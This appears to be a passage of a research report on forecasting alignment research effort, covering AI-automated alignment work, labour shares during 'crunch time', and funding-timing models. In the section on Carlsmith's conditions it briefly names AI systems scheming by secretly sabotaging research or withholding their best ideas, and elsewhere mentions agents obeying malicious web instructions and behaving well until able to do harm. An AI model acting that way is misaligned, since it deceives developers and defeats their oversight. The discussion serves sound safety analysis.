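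A later study from Anthropic, published in August 2026, had Claude Opus 4.8 agents try to fix one alignment failure at a time, such as deception or vulnerability to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). The company chose failures that existing benchmarks measure, so that it could score the fixes objectively. It left out problems like supervising systems that are smarter than their supervisors, where the people judging an agent's work could miss its mistakes. The experiments therefore cover the part of alignment research that is easiest to automate.

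### How far the speed-up extends

Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* argues that some alignment research is easier to automate than the rest because people can judge its results more easily. While much capabilities research only has to raise a score on some metric, much alignment research resembles ordinary science, where people have a good record of judging whether a hypothesis fits the data or a proof is correct. The hardest work to judge is conceptual research, such as deciding what would count as evidence that a system smarter than people is safe. Experiments and proofs settle little there, so people have to rely on reasoning, as they do in philosophy.

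Carlsmith is fairly optimistic that automated experiments can help with the conceptual part too, for example by testing methods for supervising AI or detecting deception. Cotra expects AI to help least with work far from machine learning and programming, but points out that a large part of safety research is close to both.

Theory may be another exception. Geoffrey Irving, who leads Resolution, argued in a June 2026 interview with Tom Reed that theoretical alignment work is unusually easy to automate because AI can propose conjectures, search for counterexamples and check proofs. AI's recent results in mathematics support this, although when a proof is about a simplified model, someone must still judge whether the model resembles a real system.

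Irving also points out that developers can repeat a failed capabilities experiment but may not get a second chance after a serious alignment failure. Alignment researchers therefore have to check their results more thoroughly, which takes time.

Amdahl's law applies here too. If choosing questions and judging results take 40% of an alignment researcher's time, and AI speeds up only the remaining work, by a factor of ten, the researcher gets 2.2 times as much done. If the work AI doesn't speed up takes 10% of the time, which may be closer to the truth for capabilities research, the figure is 5.3.

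Thomas Kwa of METR has applied similar reasoning to programmers at Anthropic. If half of their work is not coding, and nothing can substitute for that half, even instant coding could only double their output. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions. The 40% in the example is a guess, and no one seems to have measured how alignment researchers divide their time.

### Carlsmith's conditions

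The amount of AI labour also depends on whether developers can use it safely. Carlsmith's goal is AI that safely does alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. It has three conditions:

- Evaluation: people must be able to tell good alignment research from bad, including research that experiments and proofs can't settle.
- Scheming: developers must prevent AI systems from secretly working against them, or get good research from the systems anyway. A scheming system could sabotage its research or hold back its best ideas.
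- Resources: developers must provide enough time, data, computing power and staff.

*Alignment Bootstrapping Is Dangerous* rejects the idea of relying on AI to solve alignment. It argues that companies doing so are admitting they can't solve it themselves, and are tackling a problem of unknown difficulty with an untried technique.

Carlsmith argues that aligning a human-level research system should be no harder than aligning superintelligence, so if people could align superintelligence alone, they could instead align the research system first and then have its help. This is a good reason to try, but it doesn't show that a company will succeed before its rivals build something more dangerous.

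AI labour that fails the first two conditions can be worse than none. If agents produce 10,000 researcher-years of subtly wrong work and nobody notices, a developer may believe that cumulative effort has passed the required level and deploy a system it would otherwise have held back. Forecasters should therefore count only the AI labour whose results people can trust.

### Crunch time and the missing share

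Carlsmith's third condition is the main concern in Cotra's account of "crunch time", the period after AI has automated AI research but before it becomes too powerful to control. Cotra thought this period might last only about 12 months by default. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all plan to use AI systems more in their safety work as the systems improve, but when Cotra spoke to 80,000 Hours, none had said what share of its AI labour would go to safety.

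AI labour on alignment is the product of two quantities:

a(t) = R(t) × s(t)

Here R is the companies' total AI research capacity, measured in human researchers, and s is the share they give to alignment. Cotra's example was a company with AI labour equal to 100,000 very capable people, of whom perhaps only 100 (0.1%) would work on safety. She considered this failure to redirect labour the most likely reason the plan would fail, ahead of alignment being too hard.

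The table applies several shares to an R of 100,000 for one year. It uses the additive model, with 1,000 human researchers and the same past stock and required effort as before.

| Share given to alignment | AI researcher-years | Completion probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 | 4% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 7% |
| 10% | 10,000 | 21% |
| 50% | 50,000 | 40% |

If 0.1% of AI labour goes to alignment, AI systems add a tenth as much work as the human field does, and if 50% does, they add fifty times as much. A 6% share, equal to safety's share of Anthropic's research compute in July, would give a completion probability of 16%. But compute isn't the same as labour, and competition could lower the share once AI labour becomes the main source of a company's lead.

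Giving alignment a larger share of the labour would also delay the deadline. If capabilities progress rises with the square root of capabilities labour, raising alignment's share from 1% to 50% slows that progress by 29%. A 12-month crunch time would become about 17 months, and the completion probability would rise from 40% to 44%. The delay would be shorter if growth in computing power also drove progress.

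Companies could agree to spend half of their computing power on safety, so that none of them fell behind the others. Cotra expected such a contract to face antitrust problems. A legal requirement would need regulators to decide which projects count as safety research, and she thought they lacked the technical staff to do so. She preferred that companies raise the share gradually as their models improve, because large organisations are bad at changing direction suddenly.

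Companies also need to recognise when crunch time has begun. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold by mid-July, almost four months before METR published the review.

### Why companies might not redirect AI labour

Michael Dickens, who writes about AI risk, doubts that AI companies will put most of their human-level AI systems on alignment. They already employ plenty of researchers with human-level intelligence, he argues, and they put most of them on capabilities. If it will make sense to put most of the AI systems on alignment, he asks, why doesn't it make sense to do the same with people now? Parmy Olson counted only 3.4% of staff at four leading companies working on safety full time, which supports his claim about current staffing.

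A company might answer that present systems aren't dangerous enough to justify such a change, but that human-level systems will be. Dickens replies that the leading company will then have a rival a few months behind, and so will have the same excuse as today. A company that intends to put safety first later could show it by doing more for safety now.

Critics of this argument say alignment's share of research may not need to rise. If a company keeps 5% of its research on alignment while AI multiplies its total research capacity by 20, alignment labour also grows 20-fold and keeps pace with capabilities, unless the difficulty of alignment grows faster than that of capabilities. Dickens accepts that 5% might be enough but thinks it probably won't be.

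Another reply is that extra labour may help alignment more than capabilities. Capabilities experiments need a great deal of computing power, so additional AI researchers may have to wait for chips, whereas alignment theory and many small alignment experiments need little. Some alignment research also needs a lot of computing power. Anthropic's interpretability researchers once estimated that finding every concept represented inside one of the company's models would take more computing power than training the model took.

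Companies also have commercial reasons to work on alignment, because customers won't trust an agent that obeys malicious instructions hidden in a web page. This could greatly increase the share of AI labour spent on alignment, but mostly for work on failures that customers notice, because they would still buy a model that behaves well until it has the chance to do serious harm.

Companies' current staffing is the best available guide to how much of their AI labour they will assign to alignment, and it suggests a share below 10%. A forecaster who assumes 50% needs to explain what would make companies change their allocation.

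### AI labour brings the deadline closer

The labour that could speed up alignment is already speeding up capabilities. If capabilities progress runs c times as fast as before, a deadline that was T years away arrives in T/c years. A steady field of h people, each sped up m times, then does

h × m × T/c

researcher-years of work before it. So what counts is m/c, the speed-up in alignment relative to the speed-up in capabilities.

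Suppose the deadline was ten years away at the old pace of capabilities progress, and that pace has doubled, as METR estimates for Anthropic. Without AI labour in either capabilities or alignment research, 1,000 researchers would have done 10,000 researcher-years of work by the deadline and had a 20% chance of finishing. The table shows the results for a deadline five years away.

| Speed-up of alignment research | Researcher-years | Completion probability |
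|---|---|---|
| None | 5,000 | 13% |
| 2 times | 10,000 | 20% |
| 5 times | 25,000 | 30% |
| 10 times | 50,000 | 39% |

If the time before transformative AI falls from ten years to five, a field of constant size must work twice as fast to do the same amount of alignment research. A growing field needs a larger speed-up because it loses its last years, when it would have had the most researchers. With 25% annual growth, the field would do 37,000 researcher-years of work in ten years but only 9,200 in five, so it would have to work about four times as fast.

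If alignment researchers got the tenfold speed-up that Cotra infers for Anthropic's staff, AI would leave both the steady field and the growing one far ahead. With the 2.2-fold speed-up from the example in which 40% of the work stays slow, the steady field gains slightly, but the growing field does only 20,000 researcher-years of work instead of 37,000, and its completion probability falls from 36% to 28%.

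The acceleration may not stop at a factor of two. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argue that once AI automates AI research, each improvement could lead to the next quickly enough to overcome diminishing returns. If the speed-up compounds, Cotra's simplest extrapolation of METR's findings implies that superintelligence would arrive within a year. Alignment research would speed up too, but hiring, training, legislation and negotiations between governments would take as long as they do now.

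Fast growth also makes the point of no return matter more. If AI labour triples every year, a point of no return seven and a half months before transformative AI halves the AI labour done in time to help.

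## How much the chance of finishing depends on the assumed trajectory

The following example holds the other inputs fixed to show how much the choice of trajectory matters. This year's effort is 1 unit, and effort is assumed to have grown by 25% a year until now, which makes the past stock about 4.5 units. Required effort is assumed to be log-uniformly distributed between that stock and 1,000 times as much. If the field has 1,000 researchers, a unit is 1,000 researcher-years and the upper limit is about 4.5 million researcher-years.

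### Three trajectories and three deadlines

Cumulative effort after T years depends on the trajectory:

- Continued growth at 25% a year gives 4.48 × 1.25ᵀ.
- Effort held flat from now on gives 4.48 + T.
- In the surge case, effort grows by 25% a year until two years before the deadline, then jumps to ten times the level it has reached and stays there. This gives (4.48 + 20) × 1.25ᵀ⁻².

The same logarithmic formula as before gives the completion probabilities. For example, three more years of growth bring the total to 8.8 units, 1.95 times the past stock, so the probability of finishing is log(1.95)/log(1,000), or about 10%.

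| Arrival | Continued growth | Flat from now | Growth, then surge |
|---|---|---|---|
| In 3 years | 10% (8.8 units) | 7% (7.5 units) | 28% (31 units) |
| In 10 years | 32% (42 units) | 17% (14 units) | 50% (146 units) |
| In 20 years | 65% (389 units) | 25% (24 units) | 83% (1,359 units) |

If transformative AI arrives in three years, the chance of finishing is only 2 percentage points lower if the field stops growing than if it keeps growing, while a surge adds 18 points. If it arrives in 20 years, stopping growth lowers the chance by 40 points, more than twice what the surge adds.

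The surge adds 18 points at every deadline because it always multiplies the total by 3.5. The cost of flattening rises with the length of the wait. In terms of the continuous growth rate k, it is

[kT − ln(1 + kT)] / ln(1,000)

At 25% growth, this passes 18 points after just over 11 years. A forecaster who expects transformative AI before then should spend more time on whether a surge will happen than on the long-run growth rate.

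A late surge can't make up for a long period of flat effort. If the field stays the same size until the last two years and then has ten times as many people, the chance of finishing by a 20-year deadline is 33%, about half the chance with growth and no surge. For a three-year deadline, the chance is 25%, almost as high as with growth followed by a surge. So the view that today's headcount doesn't matter because most of the work will come at the end is reasonable only for someone who expects a short deadline.

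Holding effort flat from today is an extreme case. If a field of 1,000 grows but levels off towards a ceiling of 3,000, the chance of finishing within ten years is 25%, roughly halfway between the results for flat effort and for growth without a ceiling. With a ceiling of 10,000, the chance is 30%, just below the 32% without one.

If the three dates are equally likely, the average chance of finishing is 36% with growth, 16% with flat effort and 54% with the surge. If the odds are instead 60% for three years, 30% for ten and 10% for twenty, the averages fall to 22%, 12% and 40%. Giving the earliest date more weight cuts the gap between growing and flat effort from 19 points to 10, but leaves the surge's gain over growth unchanged.

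The assumed growth rate also matters, because it determines both how much research effort has already accumulated and the path of future effort. For a ten-year deadline, flattening lowers the chance of finishing by 11 percentage points if the field has been growing at 20% a year, and by 27 points if it has been growing at 40%.

### A weaker surge

The 18-point gain assumes that a surge happens and that effort can jump tenfold at once. If the surge has only a 40% chance of happening, the expected gain is 7 points. If it happens but lasts one year instead of two, the gain is 14 points, about three-quarters of the two-year gain.

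Recruits alone could not raise the chance of finishing by 18 points. In the slower and faster recruitment cases described earlier, a field of 1,000 people with two years' notice gained only 440 and 2,300 extra researcher-years, which would add about 1 and 4 points in this example. A gain of 18 points would need another source, most plausibly AI labour.

Surge work may also be worth less per unit, because much of it comes from newcomers and some steps have to happen in order. If it is worth a quarter as much as ordinary work, the 20 units done in the last two years count as 5. Growth without the surge would have produced 2.5 units in those years, so the surge adds only 2.5 units, and the amount it adds to the chance of finishing falls from 18 points to about 4. If surge work is worth less than an eighth as much as ordinary work, the field would do better without the surge.

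### Diminishing returns to effort

The estimates so far assume that doubling research effort doubles output. Cook and Corlouer assumed much weaker returns, with output proportional to spending raised to the power 0.3. If the same exponent applies to effort, a field whose effort grew by 25% a year increased its output by only 7% a year. Total past output then equals about 15 years of output at today's rate, instead of 4.5, so each further year adds a smaller fraction to the total. The table still covers a 1,000-fold range of difficulty, but measures difficulty in output.

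| Arrival | Continued growth | Flat from now | Growth, then surge |
|---|---|---|---|
| In 3 years | 3% | 3% | 4% |
| In 10 years | 10% | 7% | 11% |
| In 20 years | 19% | 12% | 21% |

The surge now adds 1.5 percentage points to the chance of finishing, because ten times the effort produces only twice the output. Flattening still lowers the chance of meeting distant deadlines, but by 7 points over 20 years instead of 40. For near deadlines, the chance is low on every trajectory.

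Gan used a different formula and reached almost the same answer for a tenfold increase. In Gan's model, half of what a company learns about safety at its normal share of safety compute needs no dedicated compute, since it comes from studying models already in use. The other half rises with the square root of the share:

Learning speed = 0.5 + 0.5 × √(safety share / normal share)

Ten times the normal share makes learning 2.1 times as fast, and twenty times makes it 2.7 times as fast. Both sets of parameters are guesses, so their agreement is not strong evidence. If the exponent were 0.6, the top of Cook's 90% range, a surge would add 7 percentage points to the chance of finishing.

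These exponents describe what happens when money or compute increases, and they may not apply to increases in the number of experienced people. But the returns to effort affect the result more than any other input examined here, and nobody has measured them for alignment.

### A narrower range of difficulty

A forecaster who knows more about how hard alignment is can use a range narrower than three orders of magnitude. The effect of narrowing the range depends on where the new range lies.

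| Required effort, relative to past stock | Arrival | Continued growth | Flat from now | Growth, then surge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 times | 3 years | 29% | 22% | 83% |
| 1 to 10 times | 20 years | 100% | 74% | 100% |
| 1 to 100 times | 3 years | 15% | 11% | 42% |
| 1 to 100 times | 20 years | 97% | 37% | 100% |
| 10 to 100 times | 3 years | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 to 100 times | 20 years | 94% | 0% | 100% |

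If the upper limit on the effort required falls and the lower limit stays at the past stock, the gaps between the trajectories' chances of finishing all grow until some trajectory is certain to succeed. With an upper limit of ten times the past stock, a surge in the next three years would add 54 percentage points to the chance of finishing.

If alignment needs at least ten times the work done so far, no trajectory finishes within three years, since even the tenfold surge brings the total to only 6.8 times the work done so far. With a 20-year deadline, the chance of finishing is 94% if effort grows and zero if it stays flat. People who are confident about how hard alignment is therefore have more reason to argue about trajectories than people who don't know, unless they think the problem is too hard or too easy for the trajectory to matter.

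### Cook and Corlouer's spending model

Cook and Corlouer modelled a single funder who controls all the philanthropic money for AI safety and chooses how much to spend each year on research and on influence over AI developers. Money M earns a return r(t) and falls with spending on research, x_R, and influence, x_I:

dM/dt = r(t) · M − x_R − x_I

The return starts at 20% a year, roughly the rate at which money in effective altruism had been growing, and falls towards 8.5%, the long-run return on American shares. The research stock R grows with spending and loses 3% of its value each year as older work becomes less relevant:

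dR/dt = x_R^0.3 − 0.03R

Influence follows a similar equation but loses value at 25% a year, and it becomes more expensive as other groups compete for it. The two stocks combine into a single measure of preparedness, S. If AGI arrives at time t, the chance of success is a logistic function of S:

Q = 1 / (1 + exp(−l · (S − S₀)))

The funder maximises the average of Q over possible arrival dates, with a discount of 2% a year for other catastrophes.

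On the logistic curve, each extra unit of preparedness multiplies the odds of success by the same factor. Cook's best guess was a 10% chance of success if AGI arrived in 2022, with l at 0.15. At that value, each unit multiplies the odds by 1.16, so it would take about 15 more units to reach a 50% chance. The first of these units adds 1.4 percentage points to the chance of success, while a unit added when the chance is near 50% adds 3.8. With a log-uniform distribution, the first extra unit always adds the most.

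In this model, the effect of more money still follows the logarithmic rule fairly closely. The objective was 0.32 with the funding available in 2022, 0.67 with ten times as much starting money, and 0.09 with a tenth as much.

The table shows how much the best spending schedule improves on one that spends 2% of capital a year on research and 2% on influence. The figures are proportional gains in the objective, and Cook and Corlouer describe them as lower bounds within the model.

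| Difficulty | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 38% | 18% | 12% |
| Medium | 39% | 15% | 12% |
| Hard | 12% | 6% | 2% |

The funder's spending schedule matters most when AGI arrives early, whereas continued growth in the worked comparison matters most when AGI arrives late. These results are compatible because the funder starts with a large reserve and can spend it at once, so faster spending is closer to an immediate surge than to steady growth. If AGI arrives early, a funder who spends 4% a year still has most of the money, and the unspent money has not improved safety.

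A fire alarm shortly before AGI raised the objective by 36% if the funder spent a tenth of its money over six months, and by 56% if it spent a fifth over a year. If the baseline was the same 0.32, those gains are 11 and 18 points. The funder spends at the same yearly rate in both cases, so the extra gain comes from the warning lasting twice as long. The prospect of an alarm also raised the best rate of spending before it, which counts against citing a future surge as a reason to wait.

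The 36% and 56% figures deserve little weight, however. Research spending during the alarm has an exponent of 0.05 instead of 0.3, so a tenfold increase in spending would raise output by only 12%. Because the exponents differ, the relative value of spending in the two periods changes if money is counted in thousands of dollars instead of millions. One reader pointed out this error, and Cook planned to correct it. The error doesn't affect the main spending schedules, which assume no alarm.

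### Which of the 2022 results are out of date

The recommended spending rates are now out of date. Cook and Corlouer estimated that at least $4 billion was available for AI safety, as a share of about $32 billion of wealth in effective altruism. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, held $17 billion of that wealth, and FTX went bankrupt within weeks of publication. Losing his share roughly halves the starting money, which lowers the model's objective from 0.32 to 0.22. A six-month fire alarm would have raised the objective by about the same amount.

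Forecast arrival dates have also moved earlier. In October 2022 the median forecast on the prediction site Metaculus was 2040, which was the middle case in the model. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that several independent methods now give earlier dates, and that some heads of AI companies expect human-level AI by 2029. The 2030 column is now the most relevant of the three in the table. In the best schedules for a 2030 median, funders spend about 25% to 35% of their capital a year during this decade. In 2022 they spent at most 3%, but the $1 billion that Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026 would be a quarter of the capital estimated in 2022.

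Other results come from the form of the equations and don't depend on the 2022 inputs. Money unspent when AGI arrives buys no safety, so earlier dates favour faster spending. Effort still matters most near the middle of the S-shaped curve. Cook also points out that the model covers money, research and influence but not labour. Spending in the model therefore produces research immediately, with no delay for hiring and training.

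Cook and Corlouer expected the biggest weakness of their analysis to be that it omits research other people fund. The omission is harmless if outsiders do little research, but the funder's own schedule hardly affects the chance of finishing if they do a lot. This weakness has become more serious because AI companies may now spend at least as much on safety as philanthropists do.

A forecast for one funder can't substitute for a forecast of the whole field. In the worked comparison, suppose philanthropists fund half of the past stock and half of this year's effort, and the other half keeps growing by 25% a year. If the philanthropic half stops growing, the completion probability for a 20-year deadline falls from 65% to 56%, a loss of 9 points, compared with 40 when the whole field stops growing. For a 10-year deadline, the loss is 6 points instead of 15.

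### Dickens's models of when to give

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?* (Dickens, 2021) addresses a similar question with a simpler model. Donors decide once a decade how much to spend on safety research and invest the rest. Both the spending needed to make AGI safe and the date it arrives follow log-normal distributions, which are bell curves on a logarithmic scale. Everyone dies if AGI arrives before the donors have spent enough. Otherwise, the donors benefit from whatever money is left.

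With a median arrival date around 2050, the best spending rate peaked at 3% of capital a year. With a median ten years away, it was 5% for the first decade, and with a median 100 years away, it was zero for the first 50 years. Dickens called this a toy model and trusted only the direction of the result, that earlier dates favour faster spending.

The rates are low partly because the model assigns value to leftover money. One reader objected that a slightly larger fortune hardly matters compared with surviving. In an earlier version of the model, where the only goal was to minimise the risk of extinction, donors spent much more each decade and sometimes spent everything at once. Dickens added the value of leftover money to test whether the conclusion would hold when donors had something else to buy.

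A log-normal distribution for required effort is arguably more realistic than the log-uniform one, since few people think the extremes of a range are as likely as the middle. It also makes the trajectory matter more for distant deadlines. The results below use a log-normal with the same centre and spread as the range in the worked comparison, excluding all values below the past stock.

| Arrival | Continued growth | Flat from now | Growth, then surge |
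|---|---|---|---|
| In 3 years | 4% | 3% | 19% |
| In 10 years | 24% | 9% | 48% |
| In 20 years | 68% | 15% | 87% |

Over 20 years, flattening now lowers the chance of finishing by 53 percentage points instead of 40, because the field never gets near the middle of the curve. With a three-year deadline, the surge still matters far more than growth.

In a reply to a reader, Dickens adapted the model to labour. People could either do research or build the field's capacity, which grew by 20% a year. If current capacity was 1% of the median requirement and AGI had a median date of 2050, the best plan was to do no research until 2050 and then put about 30% of each decade's labour into it. This is an extreme case of a planned surge, and it works only if AGI almost certainly won't arrive early. If AGI arrived in three years, the field would have added nothing to its past stock of research, and its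 chance of finishing would be zero. Dickens doubted that this version modelled labour correctly.

*Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines* (Dickens, 2026) assumes a median of seven years until transformative AI. It starts from the rule that a donor who knew the date would give the same amount every year until then. If five and ten years are equally likely, the donor spreads half the money over five years and half over ten, giving 15% of the starting fortune a year for the first five years and 5% a year for the next five. With a full probability distribution around the seven-year median, the donor gives about 20% of the starting fortune in the first year.

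Most of the rise from 3% to 20% comes from the change of method, because the 2021 model gave only 5% even with a median of ten years. The 2026 model ignores investment returns and gives leftover money no value, and both favour spending sooner.

### Saving money for a surge

A donor could deliberately create a surge by saving now and spending near the deadline. In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, the philosopher Will MacAskill and the researcher Tom Davidson write that investments could plausibly grow 10-fold to 100-fold, and that donors should save most of their money to spend while AI is rapidly improving itself.

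In *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, a post written for Manifund, Carol N (2026) argues that a large donor should give 30% to 50% of its current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. Carol N reports that MacAskill would have the donor give about 5%. Many future donors already hold shares in AI companies, so their fortunes would grow along with the saver's. A donor who could provide half of this year's funding might therefore provide a tiny share later, even if their money grew tenfold. New organisations also need years to grow, whatever their budgets.

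The argument about other donors follows from the logarithmic rule, but the returns to effort matter just as much. Suppose transformative AI is three years away, effort would otherwise be flat, and donors hold back half the money for two years, multiply it by ten and spend it in the third year. If output is proportional to money, the probability of completion rises from 7% to 19%. If output is proportional to money to the power 0.3, it rises from 2.7% to 3.2%.

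The plan also does worse if AI arrives earlier than expected. If the deadline comes after two years, before the donors have spent their savings, the completion probability is 3% instead of 5%, even with proportional returns. MacAskill and Davidson would reply that AGI isn't a hard deadline for spending. Whether they are right depends on when research stops being useful, not on investment returns.

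### McAleese's straight line

Stephen McAleese's *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) gives no explicit trajectory for research effort. It starts from a guess that superintelligent AI built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe. It then assumes that each further year of alignment research lowers that risk by about 1 percentage point, so solving the problem would take about 50 years.

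McAleese considered several effects that could make progress depart from this line. Researchers solve the easier problems first, which slows later progress. More researchers speed it up, though each may get less done. Work also becomes more relevant as the first dangerous systems get closer. McAleese guessed that these effects would roughly cancel out.

Progress follows a straight line if effort grows at a constant rate and returns are logarithmic. If effort grows 25% a year, the straight line implies that alignment could require up to 70,000 times the work already done. With the 1,000-fold limit used above, it implies that effort grows only 15% a year. Assuming a straight line seems neutral, but it requires a fairly strong assumption about the size of the field.

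If effort stops growing, the risk falls more and more slowly instead of at a steady rate. With the 70,000-fold limit and flat effort, the risk is 42% after 20 years and 39% after 50, compared with 30% and zero if effort keeps growing.

McAleese used the line to ask whether delaying superintelligence would make humanity safer. On that line, a year's delay removes 1 percentage point of AI risk and adds only about 0.003 points of risk from natural disasters, nuclear war and climate change combined. Risks from other new technologies, such as engineered pandemics, are larger. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* puts them at about 8% in total this century, or 0.08 points a year if spread evenly.

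On these figures, a delay is worthwhile as long as effort keeps growing and the problem remains unsolved. If effort is flat, the benefit of another year of delay falls from 1 point to 0.18 points after 20 years, and to less than 0.08 points after about 52. Flat effort therefore weakens the case for a long delay but hardly affects the case for a short one.

The paper's 2022 estimates of when transformative AI will arrive, mostly around 2040, are out of date, and its 50% starting risk was always very uncertain. The comparison between a year of research and a year of other risks still works with new numbers, as long as users state how fast alignment research is growing.

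### Gan's models of the final 18 months

The two models by Gan start much later than the others, when AI has fully automated software engineering. They use a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which AI takes 18 months from that point to beat the best human experts at nearly everything. If companies keep giving safety its usual 5% of compute, the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Three-quarters of that risk falls in the last three months.

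In this scenario, effort matters most at the beginning. A 12-month pause at the start, with the compute for capabilities research moved to safety, cuts the chance of catastrophe to 15%. Near the end of the 18 months, a short pause of the same kind would increase the risk, because keeping a dangerous model in operation would add more risk than the extra research could remove.

Gan also tested the argument for waiting to pause until better models make safety research easier. Even if research became three times as productive by the end, an immediate pause remained best. Waiting helped substantially only if half of all earlier safety knowledge also became useless. The best time to pause was then after nine months, which left a 27% risk, compared with 30% for an immediate pause. This 3-point difference is much smaller than the reduction from pausing at all, which was at least 45 points.

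A pause adds research time as well as research effort. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, looks at adding effort without delay by moving compute from customers to safety research and using more of it early. If customers give up about two months of service in total, a 75% chance of catastrophe falls to 51%, and a 25% chance falls to 14%.

These reductions are much larger than the power of 0.3 would suggest for a modest increase in effort, mainly because Gan assumes that research is productive. Gan starts from a judgement that strict regulation would cut the risk from 75% to 40%, treats that regulation as a 12-month pause, and works out how productive safety research must be for the pause to reduce risk that much. By this calculation, a month of research at the usual 5% share removes 8.3% of all later danger.
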